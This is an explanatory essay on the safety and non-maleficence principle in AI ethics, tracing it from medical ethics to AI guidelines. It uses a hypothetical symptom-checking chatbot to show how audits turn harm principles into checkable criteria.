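# The Safety and Non-Maleficence Principle in AI Ethics and How Audits Apply It

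## Where the principle comes from and what an audit is

Most published frameworks for AI ethics contain a principle that AI systems should not harm people. This principle goes by the names safety, prevention of harm or non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics for the duty not to cause unjustified harm or impose unjustified risk of harm. An audit is one way to check whether a system, or the organisation behind it, meets that duty. The auditor examines the system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a finding. The principle took its modern form in medicine, while auditing has a longer history in fields such as financial accounting and worker safety.

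### Non-maleficence in medical ethics

In the fourth century BCE, Hippocrates directed physicians "to help and do no harm", which the University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* quotes as an early statement of non-maleficence. The modern version dates from 1979, when the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The book proposed four principles: respect for autonomy (people's right to make their own informed decisions), beneficence (the duty to do good), non-maleficence, and justice (the fair distribution of benefits and burdens).

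The book followed a series of scandals in American medical research. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis for 40 years. The researchers kept withholding treatment even after penicillin had proved effective, as White recounts in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (2020). Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and its Belmont Report named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission treated "do not harm" as a rule within beneficence. According to Smith in *Principled effects*, Beauchamp helped write that report as a staff philosopher. In their book, however, he and Childress made not harming a separate principle.

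The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes rules against harming from rules of beneficence. Rules against harming are prohibitions, which people must follow impartially and which can justify legal punishment. Rules of beneficence require positive action, leave room to favour those close to us, and rarely justify punishing someone who does too little. The entry reports that most moral philosophers accept both as obligations, but Bernard Gert held that, outside special roles such as a doctor's, morality obliges people only to avoid causing harm. On most views, then, a company wrongs people if it carelessly releases a dangerous medical chatbot, but not if it never builds one.

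Neither duty is absolute. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) gave the standard account of how a duty can be real and still give way. Ross listed five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favours, to promote the general good, and not to harm others. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross argued, against Kant's view that lying is always wrong, that one may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, because the wrong of the lie still counts but the good of saving the friend far outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that Ross regretted the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. Surgery is an everyday medical example, in which the surgeon injures the patient but the expected benefit and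 the patient's consent justify the injury.

Ross and Beauchamp and Childress disagree about how much the good must outweigh the harm. Ross thought non-maleficence weightier than beneficence from the start, so a benefit must very substantially exceed a harm to justify it. Beauchamp and Childress gave none of their four principles automatic priority. This matters for a product that injures some users and does slightly more good to others. Ross's weighting counts against the product, though his view is clearest for deliberate harm, and most product injuries are accidents. Beauchamp and Childress would decide from the details of the case.

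They did offer a method for handling those details. *Specification* turns an abstract principle into a more definite rule. "Respect autonomy", for example, becomes a rule that doctors follow the advance directives of patients who have since lost the capacity to decide. *Balancing* means deciding which rule should prevail when two conflict, as when a physician has promised to take her son to the library and a patient urgently needs her to stay. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) reviews the main complaint against this method, that no underlying theory ties the principles together. Two careful people can therefore balance the same principles and reach opposite answers, a problem auditors also face when they apply the principle to AI.

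### How the principle reached AI

Companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish AI principles in large numbers after about 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. They counted non-maleficence in 60 of the 84, behind transparency (73) and justice and fairness (68) but well ahead of beneficence (41). They included related words such as safety, security, precaution, protection and prevention under non-maleficence, so a document could be counted without using the medical term "non-maleficence".

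*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) made the link to medicine explicit by comparing 47 principles from six prominent documents with the four principles of medical ethics. The four covered most of what the documents proposed, and the group added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. The group also found it unclear whether the warnings about AI applied to the developers or to the technology, a question that hardly arises in medicine, where the duty not to harm binds the doctor. They decided to cover harm from either source, whether a person intends it or a machine behaves in a way nobody predicted.

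That answer helps to explain why AI documents pair non-maleficence with "safety", an engineering term. Non-maleficence is a duty, which only people and organisations can have, whereas safety is a property of a bridge, a drug or a piece of software that engineers can measure and design for. Two papers, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), brought the engineering definition to AI. They define safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. Risk is the expected loss, an average in which each outcome is weighted by its probability. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about how the system will behave that more knowledge could reduce. It needs separate attention because harmful outcomes often occur in rare or unexpected conditions, where developers have little data and an estimate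 of expected loss may be badly wrong.

The engineering definition gives a quantity to reduce, but it leaves out the moral questions of whether the remaining harm is justified and whether the people who bear it are the ones who benefit. Medicine deals with such questions every day through licensing boards, ethics committees and detailed professional codes. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development lacked equivalents. Its practitioners shared no aim comparable to the patient's health and had no legal duty to put users' interests first. They also had no long professional history, no proven methods for turning principles into practice, and no strong means of holding one another to account. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, proposed auditing as a way to narrow the gap between principle and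 practice.

### What an audit is

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process that assesses whether the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation or technical system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. An audit goes further than a code of conduct because someone must demonstrate that the behaviour matches the code. It also differs from certification, in which an outside body attests in writing that a product has reached a certain standard, because an organisation can audit itself for purely internal purposes. A weakness of the definition is that the organisation may choose the principles, so a system can pass an honest audit against undemanding criteria.

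Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and usually report to its board. They have access to documents, data and staff that outsiders do not, but they may collude with colleagues, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. Third-party auditors work for a body independent of both the developer and the user of the system. The public gives their findings more weight, but their access is usually limited.

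Audits also differ in what they examine. Take an invented chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to seek emergency care. A small company runs it, on top of a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) that a bigger company developed. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose audits at three levels:

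- A *governance audit* examines the organisation that develops the language model: its management structures, its quality controls, its records of how it built the model, and who answers for failures.
- A *model audit* examines the language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Auditors might measure its performance on standard tasks, its response to unexpected input, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract private information from its training data.
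- An *application audit* examines the finished product, here the symptom chatbot. It covers the product's intended function, its compliance with the law and its effects on people over time, so it has to continue after release.

The levels depend on one another. Model auditors can use TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness with 817 questions across 38 subject areas, including healthcare. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a strong score may still be untruthful in a specialised field, so only an application audit could establish whether the chatbot can tell a stroke from a migraine.

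The scheme also leaves a gap because it requires governance audits of the model's developer but not of the many smaller firms that build products on the model. Auditing so many scattered organisations would be hard in practice. In the example, nobody would check whether the small company has a procedure for handling reports of bad advice, even though that company deals directly with patients.

### Harm, hazard and risk in the example

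The chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 1,000 of them involve a true emergency. Its worst failure is to tell someone with an emergency to wait. It can also send people to hospital unnecessarily, which wastes their time and money, worries them, and lengthens the queue for everyone else.

*Harm* is a setback to someone's interests, usually judged against how they would otherwise have fared. A man having a heart attack might stay home because a chatbot told him to wait, when he would otherwise have called an ambulance. Any heart damage that prompt treatment would have prevented is a harm.

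A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. For example, the chatbot cannot examine anyone and depends entirely on what users type, which is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. A *failure mode* is a way the system can go wrong, described specifically enough for someone to write a test for it. "The chatbot advises waiting when a user having a heart attack describes the pain as indigestion" is a failure mode, but "the chatbot gives bad advice" is too vague to qualify.

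*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose the chatbot tells one in every 100 people with an emergency to wait, which makes ten people a month. Some will ignore the advice and some will recover anyway, so fewer than ten will come to harm, ranging from a longer illness to death. The likelihood also depends on which total an auditor divides by. Ten cases are 1% of emergencies but 0.01% of all conversations, and a company that wants to look safe will prefer the second figure.

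*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose the company adds a rule that displays the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain or trouble breathing. If the rule catches half of the dangerous cases, five people a month still receive the wrong advice. These may well be the harder cases, since a simple rule will miss users who describe their symptoms in unusual words. Epistemic uncertainty, the engineers' second quantity, also matters here, because the company may have seen so few such users that the figure of five is little better than a guess.

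### The steps of an audit

An audit for safety starts from the *principle* that the chatbot should not cause its users unjustified harm. The auditor turns this principle into *criteria*, statements specific enough that evidence can show whether the chatbot meets them. A criterion might cap the share of emergencies in which the chatbot advises waiting. Turning the principle into criteria is what Beauchamp and Childress call specification, and it requires a moral choice that the principle does not settle. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should not harm people, but that does not determine whether the limit should be one in 100 or one in 1,000. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

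The auditor then looks for *failure modes*, including ones the criteria don't cover. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed standards, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how it could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give adequate assurance for language models. Next, the auditor runs *tests* to estimate how often each failure occurs and under what conditions. The auditor uses the results to make a *judgement of risk*, deciding whether the harm that could still occur is acceptable for this use, given its likelihood and severity.

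That judgement can conflict with other principles, so the auditor also has to do some *weighing*, the counterpart of balancing in medical ethics. A chatbot that sent all 100,000 people to hospital would never tell someone with an emergency to wait, but it would be useless. One that required a full medical history might give better advice but leave users with less privacy. The audit ends with a *report* to the people who need the finding, starting with the company's management. The auditor can use it to recommend changes, but the company decides whether to make them.

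## What the principle requires and what counts as harm

The principle that AI should not harm people has several versions. Some authors rule out all harm, while others rule out only unreasonable risk. They also disagree about whether distress, lost income or damage to democracy counts as harm, and philosophers and computer scientists dispute when a system has harmed someone. The version an auditor chooses can determine whether the symptom chatbot passes.

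### How common the principle is

Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence in 60 of 84 documents, or 71%. Two of the three authors, Ienca and Vayena, then repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and found it in 84 of 116 documents, or 72% (*AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2020). No principle appeared in all 116, and transparency, the most common, was absent from 15. The close match between the two reviews is weak confirmation, because the later one drew on the earlier one's sample and used almost the same list of key words.

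Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and divided the principles differently. One category joined safety with reliability, security and trustworthiness, and appeared in 78% of the documents. It was the category private companies included most often, in 87.5% of their documents. Another category joined non-maleficence with beneficence, and appeared in 74% of the Asian documents but only 34.4% of the American ones. How common the principle looks therefore depends on whether a promise of reliable technology counts as a promise not to harm. A reliable system can still cause harm, as when a chatbot gives the same wrong advice every time.

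The documents also differ on what harm is. Jobin and colleagues found that harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. They cite seven or eight documents for each of these but only two for psychological harm. A few documents named unusual harms, such as the loss of skills or "radical individualism". A year later, Ienca and Vayena listed both psychological and bodily harm among the most common concerns.

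Jobin and colleagues noticed that some documents would avoid harm no matter what, while others would balance it against benefits. They also suggested that references to non-maleficence outnumber references to beneficence partly because people give bad things more weight than good ones. Ross would have explained the difference by saying that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to do good.

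### Four versions of the principle

Four influential texts show how much the wording varies. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, includes "prevention of harm" among its principles. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, has one clause on doing no harm and another on safety and security. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) draws its version from six earlier documents.

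| Text | What it rules out | Misuse and attack | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Causing or worsening harm | Both | People, especially vulnerable people; also the environment and other living beings |
| UNESCO | Harm to any person or community, and uses of AI out of proportion to their aim | Attack explicitly; misuse mainly through a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance | People, communities, society and ecosystems |
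| OECD | Unreasonable safety and security risks | Foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" | Nobody named in the safety clause; other clauses cover human rights |
| Floridi and Cowls | Harm from overuse or misuse, with no stated threshold | Both | People's privacy and security, and humanity as a whole through caution about AI's future capabilities |

The European group wrote that AI systems should "neither cause nor exacerbate harm". Read literally, this means the symptom chatbot violates the principle as soon as one person is harmed by following its advice. But in a more detailed requirement in the same guidelines, the group asked developers to minimise unintentional harm and prevent "unacceptable harm". That wording allows some harm, so an auditor could find that the chatbot meets the requirement even though it violates the principle.

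UNESCO's text contains a similar tension. Under its statement of values, no person or community should suffer harm, "whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally". Its do-no-harm clause is more practical. Where harm is possible, someone must assess the risk and take measures to prevent it. Whoever chooses to use AI must also justify that choice, and the choice of method, on three grounds:

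- The method is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim.
- It does not violate human rights or the other basic values in the Recommendation.
- It suits the context and rests on rigorous science.

The chatbot's aim of getting sick people to the right care is legitimate. Proportionality is harder to show, because a printed list of warning signs might achieve much of the same benefit with less risk. The requirement for rigorous science means there should be evidence from people like the chatbot's users, because a language model that does well in medical exams may do badly with frightened people who leave out some of their symptoms.

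UNESCO also says a human should make the final decision where life and death may be at stake. The company could reply that users decide for themselves whether to go to hospital, but people who ask a chatbot whether their chest pain is serious are in a poor position to overrule it.

Under the OECD's clause, which is the least demanding, systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision strengthened it by requiring, where appropriate, a way to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The word "unreasonable" allows for useful products that sometimes hurt people, such as cars and medicines, but it gives an auditor no number to test against.

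All four texts cover more than accidents, so an audit that looked only for honest mistakes would fall short of all of them. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) separates accidents from attacks by intent, calling unintended harm a safety incident and malicious harm a security event. It is a safety incident if the chatbot misreads an unusual description of a heart attack, but a security event if an outsider secretly alters its medical guidance, even though the patient may suffer the same injury.

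The choice of text also affects what the auditor tests. The European group asked for particular attention to vulnerable people and to situations where one side has more power or information. An auditor who follows it would check separately how the chatbot treats children, older people and those who write in a second language, which the OECD's safety clause does not call for.

Floridi and Cowls include privacy within non-maleficence, so they would count a leak of a chatbot's conversations as a failure to avoid harm. UNESCO treats privacy as a separate principle, so an auditor who checked only its safety clause could pass a chatbot that leaks conversations.

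### Which kinds of harm count

Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries developed modern system safety between the 1950s and the 1980s. They concentrated on physical harm to people, property and, later, the environment. This focus made sense for machines that followed fixed rules and had little effect beyond their own site. Physical injuries are also easy to observe and count, and nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. Habli extends the engineers' approach to AI by defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

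That definition leaves open what counts as harm, and the range of things counted has grown. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of Haslam's examples was bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later spread "vertically" to milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintended ones, and "horizontally" to new settings, such as offices and the internet. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has spread in both directions, vertically to include low mood as well as trauma, and horizontally to include social injustice and human extinction.

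They take no position on whether this is progress. A wider concept makes developers state which harms they have considered, and it draws attention to suffering that engineers used to overlook. It also sets researchers against one another and makes it easier for a company to present general improvements in a model as improvements in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, including Habli, take a middle position in *Risk of What?* (2025). They propose counting psychological harm as well as physical harm, but no other kinds. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, a deliberately low threshold that covers passing frustration as well as illness. On their view, a system that frustrates people can still be safe, because safety requires only that the risk be acceptable.

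They mainly argue that AI systems can do serious psychological damage, as social media did before them. They note that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological", and cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Three chatbots promoted eating disorders in answer to 23% of the group's prompts, and 32% of the pictures from three image generators showed unhealthy bodies. The prompts used phrases such as "thinspiration", so these figures do not describe ordinary use, and the tests measured what the systems produced, not how anyone felt afterwards. The results still show that a system can put a vulnerable person at risk without physical contact.

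The group would leave out systemic harms, which are broad effects on communities and institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Part of the reason is that a safety engineer has to identify a harm, estimate its likelihood and judge whether the risk is acceptable, which is hard to do for systemic harms. They build up over years, have many political and economic causes besides AI, and may not be visible in a model's outputs. By contrast, clinicians already have questionnaires and health statistics for assessing psychological harm.

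Fearnley and colleagues also fear that "safety" would lose its meaning. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 that the word had stretched to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking America's workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and colleagues acknowledge these harms but assign them to "ethical AI", a larger project that includes safe AI.

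Some critics consider this scope too narrow. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that powerful organisations use digital technology for profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy, and that making AI safe means protecting those values too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, includes a call to consider harms from warfare, climate change, policing and the software that decides who qualifies for welfare. It also raises the question of whether car safety includes air pollution.

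The pollution example shows a weakness in the middle position. Air pollution damages people's lungs, which is physical harm, but it comes from millions of cars and decades of planning, which makes it systemic. A single harm can be both because "physical" describes what happens to the victim and "systemic" describes how it comes about. Similarly, if the chatbot told women with heart attacks to wait more often than it told men, because its training data contained fewer descriptions of women's symptoms, discrimination would cause heart damage.

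Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) handle such cases better in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They place discriminatory bias under non-maleficence, partly for convenience and partly because discrimination is plausibly always a hazard, even when it harms nobody. Habli contributed to both papers, which are compatible if the auditor treats discrimination as a source of harm and leaves open whether it is also a harm in itself.

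The argument from measurement does not always favour the middle position either. An auditor can check for discrimination by comparing the chatbot's error rates for men and women, but checking for distress may require following users for months. Including psychological harm also brings some systemic harms back in. Fearnley and colleagues mention the distress of people whom automated systems wrongly accused of debt or whom police wrongly arrested, and a critic could see either case as primarily an injustice. The proposal also moves economic harms to ethics, although safety engineers have always counted damage to property, and a user who pays for an unnecessary ambulance might reasonably object.

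Other critics think a definition of harm that includes psychological harm is too broad. Fearnley and Habli report that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to establish which risks cause it. A low threshold would also count as harm some distress that a good system ought to cause, such as the fear a man feels when a chatbot correctly tells him he may be having a heart attack.

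Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that existing frameworks treat emotional harm narrowly or ignore it. They want dedicated frameworks for effects that accumulate or alter people's relationships and sense of who they are. Someone who gradually replaces friends with a chatbot may never report distress, so a test based on distress could miss the change.

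The most workable scope for a safety audit includes physical and psychological harm to identifiable people, whatever the cause, and any discrimination that changes who gets hurt. Erosion of democracy requires different experts and evidence, so an auditor can defensibly leave it out if they disclose the omission and someone else examines it.

### Defining harm by comparison

Even when everyone agrees that heart damage is a harm, it can be unclear whether the chatbot caused it. The usual test is counterfactual, comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared without the chatbot. Comparing the person's condition before and after is not enough, because a patient with a fatal disease may be sicker after a year of good treatment but would have died without it.

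In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) express this test mathematically. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients, while the other half recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the remaining 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2, about 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

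Their measure compares an action *a*, such as giving a treatment, with a default action *d*, such as giving none. In simplified form:

**Expected harm of *a* = Σ P(y under *a*, y′ under *d*) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))**

Here *y* is a patient's outcome under the action, *y′* is the same patient's outcome under the default, and *U* is the value of an outcome. *P* is the probability that a patient has that pair of outcomes, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. Because of the "max", a pair adds to the sum only when the patient would have done better under the default. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the only pair that counts is death with treatment and recovery without it. Under treatment 2, that pair has probability 0.2 × 0.5, so the expected harm is 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

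Reversing the subtraction gives expected benefit. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise the average recovery rate by 0.3, so comparing averages does not distinguish them.

Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer treatment 1. A patient who wants only to survive may have no reason to prefer either treatment, since the chance of recovery beforehand is 80% with both. A doctor who, like Ross, thinks killing one person is worse than failing to save another has more reason to prefer treatment 1.

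The measure also needs information that is hard to get. The 10% figure is correct only if treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered at the same rate as people who would have died. A trial that gave the treatment to some patients and nothing to others would reveal only the two recovery rates, 80% and 50%. Those rates are compatible with any figure from zero, if the treatment kills only people who were going to die, to 20%, if it kills only people who were going to recover. Because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, an estimate of harm in this sense depends on a causal model, a set of explicit assumptions about how the treatment works.

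Philosophers have found cases where the counterfactual test seems to give the wrong answer. Ben Bradley (2012), in *Doing Away with Harm*, imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the test implies that Batman harmed him, but most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. This is the problem of *omissions*. The formula can avoid it if the default action is "give nothing", but then someone has to decide that this is the proper default.

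Bradley's other case concerns *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the test implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

A similar case could arise with the chatbot. A man with chest pain is ready to call an ambulance, but the chatbot tells him to wait, and he suffers heart damage. If the chatbot had been offline, he would have rung an advice line that would also have told him to wait. By the counterfactual test, the chatbot did not harm him, because he would have been no better off without it. By the same reasoning, a company could escape blame because a competitor was equally bad.

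Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival definition meant to handle both problems. On their account an action harms someone when three conditions hold:

- The person's outcome is worse than a default level of well-being, which depends on what is normal or expected in the situation.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.
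- The alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Their account of causation solves the case of the advice line by letting an investigator hold some facts fixed as they actually were while imagining the action away. The man never rang the advice line, so the investigator keeps the line silent and removes the chatbot. In that scenario the man calls the ambulance, so the chatbot's advice caused him to stay home. Robin is not harmed by going without new golf clubs, because he is no worse off than the default level of well-being, which is what he could normally expect.

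This definition gives more sensible verdicts on individual cases, but much of the difficulty now lies in choosing the default. Whether a patient can "normally expect" the advice of a specialist, a nurse or a search engine is a moral and social question. The definition also determines only whether harm occurred, not how much. *Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by the same three authors, extends it to amounts of harm and warns that simply adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers, because a sum can treat a trivial harm to a great many people as worse than a catastrophe for one.

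An auditor can use the measure by Richens and colleagues to estimate how many people a system will hurt. The definition by Beckers and colleagues is better suited to investigating whether the system harmed a particular patient.

### What an auditor has to fix first

Before testing the chatbot, the auditor has to write down whose harm counts, which kinds of harm count, and what the chatbot will be compared with. Harm to users counts, but the chatbot can also harm people who don't use it. Suppose it sends 5% of its 99,000 non-emergency users to hospital each month. Those 4,950 unnecessary visits delay care for other patients.

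AI systems may also harm staff, which an audit that covered only patients would miss. Fearnley and colleagues describe a study of Dora, an automated telephone assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers warned that if Dora handled all the simple cases, clinicians would see only difficult ones and might burn out faster.

After deciding whose harm counts, the auditor can use a published list to identify the kinds of harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) divides harm into nine types, each with more specific harms. The types overlap on purpose. Deterioration in one person's health is a physical harm, while damage to public health is a societal one, and a single incident can produce several harms. The auditor should therefore record the physical, psychological and financial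 effects of a missed heart attack under one incident, because counting them separately would overstate the number of failures.

The taxonomy's definition also refers to damage to "third-parties", which might seem to exclude the chatbot's users. An auditor who adopts the list would need to say that it includes users.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Of the 1,000 people with emergencies each month, the chatbot tells ten to wait and sends 990 to hospital. Suppose everyone follows its advice, and that without it one person in five would have stayed home. If the chatbot's mistakes are spread evenly between those people and the rest, eight of the ten would otherwise have gone to hospital, and 198 of the 990 would otherwise have stayed home. Compared with no service, the chatbot leaves eight people worse off and 198 better off.

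Now consider the case where users could have called a nurse who wrongly tells only one person in 200 with an emergency to wait. On the same assumptions, the nurse would have correctly advised nearly all of the ten, and the chatbot correctly advises only about five people whom the nurse would have missed. Compared with the nurse, the chatbot leaves about ten people worse off and five better off, although the chatbot itself has not changed.

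A company that picks its own comparison will prefer one that makes its system look good. Habli argues that people affected by a system, or representatives they trust, should take part in decisions about its risks, and choosing the comparison is a good decision to involve them in. The fairest comparison is usually what users would have done without the system, which may differ among them. Someone in a city who can phone a nurse is worse off using a chatbot that gives worse advice, while someone in a remote village at night may have no other source of advice, so the auditor may need to report their results separately.

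## Turning the principle into criteria an auditor can check

After deciding whose harm counts and what to compare the chatbot with, an auditor still has to turn the principle into a statement that evidence can confirm or refute. Several organisations have published questions and requirements for this purpose. These help a company organise its thinking about safety, but they contain few tests that a product could clearly fail.

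### From principle to evidence

For the symptom chatbot, the steps might look like this:

- *Principle*: The chatbot should not cause its users unjustified harm.
- *Requirement*: It should not discourage anyone with an emergency from seeking urgent care.
- *Criterion*: It sends at least 99% of true emergencies to urgent care.
- *Indicator*: The share of emergency cases in a named test set for which it advises urgent care.
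- *Evidence*: Dated records of the test, with the cases, the chatbot's answers and its version number.

Each line is narrower than the one above, and someone has to choose how to narrow it. A "true emergency" could be a case that a panel of doctors judges urgent from the user's words, or one in which the patient turned out to need urgent treatment. The second definition is stricter because it includes people whose messages gave no hint of danger. "Urgent care" might or might not include an appointment later the same day, which would be too late for a heart attack. The criterion also needs to name the test set so that another auditor can repeat the test on the same cases. Otherwise the company could pick textbook descriptions, and the chatbot could pass without being tested on a user who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

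One criterion is rarely enough. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would meet this one, so a second criterion should limit the share of non-emergencies sent to hospital, for example to 5%. A group of users can also fare badly even when the overall figure is good. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with emergencies each month write in a second language, and eight of the ten emergencies the chatbot misses are in that group. The chatbot still sends 99% of all people with emergencies to urgent care, but only 92% of those who write in a second language.

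The criterion also measures advice, while the principle concerns harm, so the auditor has to assume that better advice leads to fewer injuries.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced a general scheme for these steps called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Its indicators are questions, such as whether the developer has documented the system's characteristics, and its observables are the possible answers, arranged in levels. The answers produce a label with a rating for each of six values. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped publish the scheme, lists reliability among the six but not safety, so an auditor interested in harm would have to write new criteria. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) adds that a system needs no minimum score to carry the label. A buyer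 could therefore see how well the chatbot had scored without knowing whether that was good enough.

*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, borrows the four levels but changes the last one, observables, to measurements from tests and simulations, such as whether a system detected a particular vehicle. An auditor can repeat these measurements but may have to take a questionnaire answer on trust.

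### Three instruments compared

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), turned its earlier European guidelines into questions that organisations can ask about their own systems. It revised the list after a trial in 2019 that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The questions on "technical robustness and safety" have four parts:

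- *Security* covers the system's exposure to attack, any cybersecurity certificate, and whether the organisation has "red-teamed" the system by having people deliberately try to make it fail.
- *General safety* covers whether the organisation has defined risks and ways of measuring them for each use, identified threats and possible misuse, and planned a backup. It also covers how the organisation decides that a change to the system calls for a new safety review.
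- *Accuracy* covers the damage that errors could do, the quality of the data, and whether the organisation monitors accuracy and tells users what level to expect.
- *Reliability and fall-back plans* covers tested plans for failure, a procedure for answers in which the system has low confidence, and the risk that a system that keeps learning will find undesirable ways to score well.

According to a footnote, accuracy may be the wrong measure for some uses. For example, only 1% of the chatbot's conversations involve an emergency, so a version that told everyone to wait would be 99% accurate but miss every emergency.

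A third party could verify some of the answers. An auditor could check whether a cybersecurity certificate exists, disconnect the chatbot from its language model to see whether the fall-back plan works, or read the opening screen to see whether users learn about the risks. Other questions are about whether the organisation "considered" or "assessed" something. A dated memo would prove that the company considered misuse, but not that it thought of the likely kinds or did anything about them.

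The group also sets no pass mark for safety. A company could decide that catching 80% of emergencies was acceptable and truthfully answer that it had defined its risk levels. The group's members decline to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements.

In one trial, people who used the list on the same system reached very different results. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, applied it to software that recommends products on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. The three researchers completed the list separately, and two senior employees of the marketplace completed it together. One researcher's answers produced a transparency score of zero, while the employees' answers produced a score of about four. Scores for robustness and safety were closer together and mostly low. The low scores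 don't prove the software was unsafe, because the assessors had little documentation and the online tool had no "don't know" option, which forced them to guess.

The company had bought the software ready-made, so its own staff could not answer some questions about how it worked. The small company behind the symptom chatbot would have the same difficulty with its language model. Tokas and colleagues argue that the safety questions are "in principle empirically verifiable" with adequate documentation, whereas questions about fairness and effects on society also require value judgements. Their study covers one product whose failures would rarely injure anyone, and it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from missing information and how much from vague questions.

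Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, come closer to what an outside auditor needs. Their catalogue, from the University of Bonn, starts from four broad principles, including "No Harm", and sets three requirements for safety and robustness:

- *Robust and open evaluation.* Developers of high-risk systems must at least test them on standard benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks, and the authors encourage them to share the results with regulators and users.
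- *Red teaming and broader impact analysis.* For high-risk systems, people must carry out some of the red teaming, and the organisation should report what they find.
- *Human oversight.* People must be able to monitor the system and intervene, with clear responsibility for doing so.

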